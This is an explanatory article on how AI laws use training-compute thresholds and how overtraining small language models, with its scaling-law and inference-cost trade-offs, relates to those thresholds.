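# Training compute thresholds and overtrained small models

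## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

A training compute threshold is a legal rule that attaches duties to an artificial intelligence model, or to its developer, once training the model has taken more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. The rules mainly target a small class of general-purpose models that could carry out a serious cyberattack, evade their developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

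Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Overtraining complicates this. A developer who overtrains trains a fairly small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because a small model costs less to run. Such a model can perform well and still fall below the legal threshold, which raises the question of whether dangerous models escape the law this way.

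### What the laws count

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions that combines them. The model takes in text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and predicts the next token. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random and the predictions are useless. The developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call the average error the loss. For a large model, the developer repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

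A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a training run takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. People who write about these laws sometimes confuse the two. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and European rules, defines the unit in the thresholds as operations per second.

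For an ordinary language model there is a simple rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 of these, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4. Running a finished model, known as inference, requires only the prediction step, so it takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, notably the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to one another, but it is good enough for most purposes.

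Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. That is 60 percent of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 6 percent of the American states' threshold of 10^26. If the developer doubled the amount of text, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the model would cross the European threshold with the same number of parameters.

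The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and fall well short of their rated speed, so a real run on A100s would take longer, though newer chips are faster.

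In a sparse model, most often a mixture of experts, the parameters sit in groups, and a small routing component selects a few groups for each token. The other groups do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula counts only the active parameters. Training a sparse model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of 600 billion parameters, in which every parameter works on every token, would need 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the same text. The first model is far below the European line and the second is well above it, so a headline parameter count is a poor guide to which side of a line a model falls on. The sparse model will generally be weaker than the 600-billion-parameter dense model, but it will usually be stronger than a dense model with 40 billion parameters and the same training compute.

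There is more disagreement about which stages of training to count. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied body of text (pre-training), then refine it with smaller runs of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The largest share they knew of for a large model was 14 percent. Counting fine-tuning would also mean re-measuring a model's compute every time a downstream company fine-tuned it. But they cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a count that excludes them may miss much of what makes a model capable.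 The 1 percent figure also predates reasoning models, which developers train with much longer runs of reinforcement learning. Legislators have mostly chosen to count the later stages too.

### Why regulators chose compute

The first reason is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of error. Loss falls as compute increases, with parameters and data growing alongside it. Compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do, which is what regulators care about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the case of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such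 jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. The article replies that in many real tasks only an exactly correct answer is useful. Either way, the smooth curve of a scaling law doesn't show the point at which models become dangerous. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for the numbers in the statutes.

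Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. The formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers have to choose both in advance to know how many chips to book and for how long. An early estimate is useful if a law is to impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. A model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists, and its users can't be counted until it is on the market.

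Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, at least in part. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many its customer used and for how long, and Heim and Koessler note that it could confirm the total without disclosing anything proprietary about the model. The check is weaker where a developer owns its data centre, and weaker still for someone who has only the finished model. Anyone with a copy can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to determine, and an overtrained model's compute is due more to its tokens than to its size.

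A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of specialised chips for months. University groups and small companies cannot afford this, so a threshold at that level does not affect them, even without a special exemption. As chips become cheaper, more developers will be able to afford a run of that size, and Heim and Koessler give this as one reason a regulator might eventually raise a threshold.

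Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. They say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so it does not cover a developer who finds a better algorithm or trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They regard improvement in algorithms as gradual progress and not as evasion, which is fair as a description of motive. The effect for the regulator is the same whatever the motive, because a capability that once required a given amount of compute now requires less.

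### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds claim less for them than critics sometimes assume. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they accept that some models above a threshold will pose little danger and that some below it could pose a great deal. They propose using the threshold as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and investigate what the model can do. Evaluations then determine which safeguards the model needs. In their view, a law may require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. Most rules in a complete system of AI regulation would not depend on compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same position and calls for a mechanism to update the threshold.

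They concede that direct risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) follow risk more closely than raw training compute does. But each is much harder to obtain, and a filter works only if it can be applied early and with little effort.

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but misdescribed the role of thresholds in the laws that use them. Versions of this exchange have recurred since. The argument that compute is a poor measure of danger counts against laws that use compute to rank models or set their safeguards, but much less against laws that use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

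A compute threshold used as a first filter can make two kinds of mistake, and one is much worse than the other. If a harmless model lands above the threshold, its developer has to run some tests and file some documents, and the tests then show that the model is harmless. If a dangerous model lands below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so the later, more accurate stages can't correct the error. The serious objection to a first filter is therefore that some models pose the risk a law is aimed at but fall below its threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that other kinds of regulation cover part of this gap, and that regulators can lower the threshold or combine it with other measures. How good that reply is depends on the statute, because statutes differ a lot in what they allow a regulator to do about a model below the threshold.

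### The legal lines in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status | Line in FLOP | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | No longer applies |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
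| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Legislature, by amending the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect at the start of 2027 | 10^26 | Legislature, by amending the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | Not law; sponsor has since revised it | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first living example of a compute threshold. A company developing a model above the threshold had to notify the federal government, report how it was protecting the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to provoke harmful behaviour. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had exceeded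 the threshold at the time, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. President Trump had by then revoked the order, on entering office, but every American frontier law since has used the same number.

The European threshold is ten times lower. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace the gap amounts to only about twenty months of progress at the frontier.

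Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As the Center for Data Innovation explains, the provider can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. That comparison is the Act's underlying test, and the compute threshold is a convenient proxy for it.

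The Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, which CSIS lists among the differences between European and American law. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and compute is only one of the criteria set out in an annex to the Act. On paper, then, the European system can correct the threshold both when it catches a harmless model and when it misses a dangerous one. But while a provider with a harmless model has every reason to say so, the Commission or its scientists must first notice a dangerous model below the threshold, and its provider has no duty under this part of the Act to help them do that.

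Under Recital 111 of the Act, as quoted by Heim and Koessler, the total includes compute for all activities meant to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training text written by another model, so under this wording the compute used to generate it also counts. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept estimates based on either the model's architecture or hardware use. As a rough test, they treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead.

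The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) allows it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for a change.

**California.** Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the Act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European recital, the definition does not mention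 synthetic data. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the Act relies directly on compute being known in advance.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, chiefly publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Act follows the filter model closely here, since the compute figure brings developers under it and they then set and apply their own capability thresholds.

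The Act uses its compute threshold both to select which models it covers and to define catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's *frontier model* will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, could give expert help with a chemical weapon, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act. The Act encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require it. It also contains no power like the Commission's to designate a smaller model. In the Act's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and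 that further legislation may then be necessary.

No agency can change California's compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Legislature then decides whether to act. The Department must consider how early a developer can tell that it falls under a definition, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are nearly the same as the arguments for using compute, and a proposal to replace it with capability tests would do badly on all of them. The Department must also align with any federal definition where consistent with the purposes of the Act, and must keep "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of development. An annual review on those terms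 is likely to keep the threshold near the top of the field, and it gives the Department little reason to consider capable models some way behind.

**New York and Illinois.** Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As first passed, it combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million and a clause on distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the distillation clause with California's wording, as Center for Data Innovation reports, and Illinois's SB 315 uses matching wording. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) treats the three laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In each state, the legislature can change the threshold by amending the statute. New York rewrote its definition within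 four months of the signing, which suggests that amendment need not be slow, though that change narrowed the law.

**Congress.** Three federal proposals were under discussion at the start of December 2026, and none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

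Two of them are very recent, and their sponsors have said they concern frontier AI without defining the frontier numerically. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which describes safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" and a law built to adapt as the technology changes. Senator Schiff's release on the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. MONITOR would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so its definition of a covered model will matter more than that of any earlier American law. The SAFE AI Act might give compute a second role, as a cap instead of a trigger. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the government's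 AI standards centre require companies to observe bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the most obvious such input.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version of the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July. Trahan has since put forward a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word, but a misprint gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations, or 260. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, sensibly reads this as 10^26. Developers' obligations also depend on further tiers based on revenue and spending.

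Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have reviewed the threshold at least every two years and could have increased it by regulation, but not lowered it. This is odd, because the same subsection directs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so they are the main reason to lower a threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous would have had to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

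## What overtraining is and why developers do it

Overtraining means training a model on many more tokens per parameter than would give the best performance for the training compute used. Under the formula C = 6ND, a developer can halve a model's parameters and double its training tokens without changing the training compute. The two models won't perform equally well, but the smaller one will cost about half as much to run.

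An overtrained language model has been trained on more data than the efficient ratio of data to model size calls for. It usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, and its predictions on new text keep improving as training continues. Overtraining is easily confused with overfitting, in which a model, according to Our World in Data, becomes too closely adjusted to its training data and struggles with new data.

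A more overtrained model can even be less prone to overfitting. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of training on repeated text, uses a formula with separate terms for undertraining and overfitting. The undertraining term shrinks as the model sees more tokens in total. The overfitting term grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of distinct text, so a small model is less prone to overfitting than a large one trained on the same collection of text.

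### Compute-optimal training

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. Until then, developers had used most of their growing compute budgets to make models larger. OpenAI, for example, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and roughly the same training compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb, and developers call a model near that ratio compute-optimal or Chinchilla-optimal.

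One of the team's methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having only D tokens. Researchers find A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

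The published values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the DeepMind team's charts, and fitted the formula again. They obtained:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The optimisation software stopped too early in the original fit, and the paper then rounded the results too coarsely. The original values implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the DeepMind team's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected values give an optimum of about 20.

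With these values, doubling either the parameters or the tokens removes a little over a fifth of the corresponding term. A developer therefore gains more from adding text when the model is very large and there is little text, and more from adding parameters in the opposite case. The split is compute-optimal when a 1 percent increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount. The two terms are nearly equal there because the two exponents are nearly equal.

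The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is more certain than the individual coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 for B, more than half of the estimate. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on compute-optimal training is robust to various changes in the analysis. The best ratio still depends on the data. A team at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it is lower for higher-quality text.

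### Why running costs change the optimum

A compute-optimal model is the cheapest way to reach a given loss if the developer never runs it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running it. Their developer chooses a target loss, estimates the total number of tokens T that the model will process for its users, counting both prompts and replies, and then picks the N and D that reach the target while minimising

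6ND + 2NT

The first term is training compute and the second is inference compute. A smaller N reduces both terms, but the developer must then increase D to keep the loss the same. At the minimum, the following condition holds:

(a × A/N^a) / (b × B/D^b) = 1 + T/(3D)

If T is zero, the right side is 1 and the condition describes the compute-optimal model. If users send and receive three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, inference takes as much compute as training and the right side is 2. The loss due to limited size should then be about twice the loss due to limited text, so the optimal model is smaller and trained on more data. This shift continues as T grows.

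The condition has no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically. They found that the best way to match a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model, when demand is only 100 billion tokens, is to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 18 percent more text. To match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model when demand is 10 trillion tokens, it is best to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. This reduces total compute by 28 percent, although training alone takes about 29 percent more. The sizes are approximate because they used the original DeepMind coefficients.

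Using a smaller model saves proportionally more money than FLOP. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues estimate that chips run at 40 to 60 percent of their rated speed during training, but as low as 1 percent during inference. In one of their comparisons, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters serves 2 trillion tokens. It uses 1.3 percent more FLOP than the model of equal quality that uses the least, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

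Small models also reply faster and fit on cheaper hardware. Developers who publish a model's parameters do not pay for most of its inference, but they want people to use it, and many users have only one or two graphics chips.

In a 2023 blog post, *Go smol or go home*, de Vries used the original coefficients to calculate how small a model can get before the extra training takes too much compute. The blog Educating Silicon later repeated the calculation with the corrected coefficients. Every row of this table describes models with the same loss.

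| Size, relative to the compute-optimal model | Training compute, de Vries | Training compute, corrected | Training tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.66 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 2.88 | 4.62 | 18.5 |
| 20% | not given | 15.4 | 77 |

A model half the compute-optimal size needs only about a quarter more training compute to reach the same loss. Below 30 percent of the compute-optimal size, the compute needed rises steeply. De Vries called this region the critical model size and regarded it as an area of diminishing returns, not a hard limit. The formula does contain a hard limit, at about 15 percent of the compute-optimal size with the corrected coefficients. A model that small can't reach the target loss however much text it is trained on, because the loss due to its limited size alone is already as high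 as the target allows.

### A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Its training compute was 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.022 for such a model. Of this, 1.817 is irreducible, 0.173 comes from the limited number of parameters, and 0.032 comes from the limited amount of training text. The parameter term is more than five times the data term, so the model is far from the compute-optimal balance.

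The training run that reaches the same predicted loss with the least compute would use about 34 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens, or 19 tokens per parameter. It would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model takes about 5.5 times as much compute, so overtraining has raised the figure that the laws count.

Running the small model takes 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and running the larger one takes 6.8 × 10^10, so the developer saves about 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP on every token served. That saving required an extra 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, which the developer recovers after serving about 11 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in under four months.

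At the break-even point of 11 trillion served tokens, the models with 8 billion and 34 billion parameters each need about 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP for training and inference combined. A model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, has the same predicted loss and needs only about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By the condition given earlier, 8 billion parameters is the best size for this loss only if the developer expects to serve about 190 trillion tokens. If each operation costs ten times as much in inference as in training, the break-even point falls to about 1.1 trillion tokens and the demand that justifies 8 billion parameters falls to 19 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore makes sense for very heavy use, or for hardware that can't hold a larger model.

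### How common overtraining has become

The largest language models grew about ten thousandfold between 2018 and 2023 and then shrank. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and response speeds that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Erdil argues that this happened mainly because demand rose much faster than developers had expected after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Inference became a large part of their spending, so they trained smaller models on more text.

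Erdil gives other reasons for the decline in size. Developers had earlier trained models on too few tokens per parameter, and some of the shrinkage came from correcting this. They also began to distil small models from larger ones. Neither change is overtraining, so a falling parameter count does not by itself show that a developer has overtrained a model. The number of tokens per parameter is better evidence, but developers of closed models rarely disclose it.

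Among models with published parameters, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to *Open-weight models*, a research page by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The following figures come from the data Epoch AI collected for that analysis.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
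|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
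| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |

Developers often prepare one large body of text and train a family of models on it. The smallest models then have the highest ratios of tokens to parameters, as with the two Llama 2 models. Meta's largest model in the table, with 405 billion parameters, has a ratio only about twice Chinchilla's.

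DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are sparse models, so their degree of overtraining depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Active parameters are the right ones to count when estimating the cost of running the model. But the inactive parameters also store things the model has learned, so the ratio of 400 overstates how much DeepSeek trained the model relative to its capacity.

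*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measures the trend another way. For each model with known compute, parameters and tokens, it divides the actual parameter count (active parameters for sparse models) by the count a compute-optimal model would have had with the same training compute. In the fitted trend, this ratio is multiplied by 0.58 each year, so models halve in size relative to the optimum about every 15 months.

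This agrees closely with Epoch AI's figure. At fixed compute, a model 0.58 times as large is trained on 1/0.58 times as many tokens, so its tokens per parameter rise by a factor of 1/0.58², or about three. Ruiloba Portilla relied partly on Epoch AI's data, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

That analysis compares models with equal training compute, whereas the worked example compared models with equal loss. Llama 3 8B is 24 percent of the size of the compute-optimal model with the same loss, but only about 10 percent of the size of the compute-optimal model that Meta could have trained with the same compute. By the corrected formula, that larger model would have had about 81 billion parameters and a loss of 1.97, compared with 2.02 for Llama 3 8B.

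### When the model answers many times

Sardana and colleagues assume in their calculation that a model answers each question once. Developers can also let a model try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is known as pass@k. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of solving it at least once in 27 attempts. A small model can make more attempts for the same money, which is another reason to prefer one.

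Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built this into the scaling laws in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, and called the result Train-to-Test scaling. They set one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for inference, 2Nk, so that a model with half the parameters gets twice as many attempts. They looked for the combination of model size, amount of training text and number of attempts that performs best. One version of their formula is the loss formula plus a term that shrinks as k grows. The other predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being harder than others.

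They fitted both versions to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. Other researchers had already trained 85 of these at ordinary ratios, and the team trained the other 21, which were heavily overtrained. They tested the models on eight simple tasks, made up of four existing benchmarks and four new sets of questions on knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. Under both versions, the optimal model was far smaller and trained on far more text than under the Chinchilla rule.

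The team also compared the trained models, using 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and a fixed inference budget. That budget allows about 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters, but one by a model with 901 million. The best overtrained model scored higher than the best compute-optimal model on all eight tasks. On the simple reasoning questions, the overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, scored 57.9 percent, and the compute-optimal model, with 901 million, scored 18.4 percent. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the scores were 49.9 and 27.3 percent. Some of the other differences mean little because both models scored near zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14 and 0.07 percent.

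Roberts and colleagues tested the formulas by fitting them to the 85 ordinary models alone and predicting the results of the overtrained ones. The version based on loss was off by 2.8 percent and the version based on accuracy by 8.4 percent, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly.

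The study gives good evidence that repeated sampling favours smaller models, but much weaker evidence about how small a frontier model should be. Its models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and its forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP, nearly 400,000 times the compute of its largest training run. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is only useful if someone can recognise the right one. Automatic tests make that easy for a computer program, but it is hard for an essay or a medical diagnosis. Erdil expects small models' advantage to reverse at large inference budgets, because they may lose track of a long text or be unable to solve the hardest problems at all.

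Some developers have nevertheless gone as far as the study recommends. Nicholas Roberts, the study's lead author, recalls in a talk published in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026) that Liquid AI released LFM2.5-350M on the day his team finished the paper. Liquid AI had trained this 350-million-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 tokens per parameter. That is 4,000 times the Chinchilla ratio and close to the study's forecast.

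### How far the formulas can be trusted

The DeepMind team fitted its formula almost entirely to models trained on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875. To test such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, and scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved as it fell.

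However, the gains were smaller than the standard method predicts. When Sardana's team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much additional text would help at higher ratios. The fitted curves became flatter as the team included runs with higher ratios, and none fitted the 150-million-parameter model well.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid et al., 2026) shows that researchers who train all their models at one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters can't reliably separate the effect of model size from the effect of data, because the two always rise together. In the paper's experiments, fits based on a range of ratios predicted new results better 97 percent of the time.

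*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) finds a problem in the formula itself, which adds the size term and the data term and so assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on model size. In two large sets of training runs at Meta and elsewhere, the benefit did depend on model size, and increasing size and data together reduced the loss by more than the formula predicts. The formula's errors reach several percent where size and data are most out of proportion. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power removes most of the error. At the scale of frontier models, the two formulas give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of up to 100, so the rule of 20 may not hold there either.

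An error of a few percent in the predicted loss can greatly change the comparison between models, because most of the loss is irreducible and the comparison depends on what is left. If the true loss of the 8-billion-parameter model is 2 percent higher than predicted, the compute-optimal model that it matches has 20 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, and the overtrained model takes 15 times as much compute to train instead of 5.5 times. If the true loss is 2 percent lower, the matching model has 64 billion parameters and the ratio is only 1.6. Two percent is about the average error that Videau and colleagues found when they used the old formula to predict longer training runs. The results of Sardana and colleagues suggest that the small model is more likely to be weaker than the formula predicts than stronger.

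De Vries warned that it was unclear whether a small model and a large one with the same loss can do the same things. Sardana's team found that average benchmark scores followed the loss closely, which suggests that the two would have similar general ability but is little evidence about any particular skill.

### The supply of text

Overtraining requires a lot of text, and matching a better model requires more. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model for 10^25 FLOP has about 310 billion parameters and is trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. A model half that size needs about 13 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3. A model a quarter of the size needs about 100 trillion, more than three times what Liquid AI used. Heavy overtraining is therefore practical for small models, but it can only moderately reduce the size needed to match the largest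 ones.

Developers can extend a limited supply of text by training on it several times. A few passes do little harm, but the model learns less from each further pass, and after many passes overfitting is a real risk. Developers can also generate synthetic text with another model. This takes additional compute, but if the other model is stronger, the model being trained benefits from distillation as well as from the extra text.

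More text also brings less and less benefit to a model of fixed size. Taken at face value, the corrected formula attributes a loss of 0.51 to the size of a model like LFM2.5-350M and only 0.025 to its limited training text, so even unlimited text would improve the model very little.

### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long pre-training can make later fine-tuning less successful. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same examples of helpful dialogue. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was worse, by up to 3 percentage points on a test of following instructions and about 2 on a set of science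 questions. It performed only as well as a copy with half as much pre-training.

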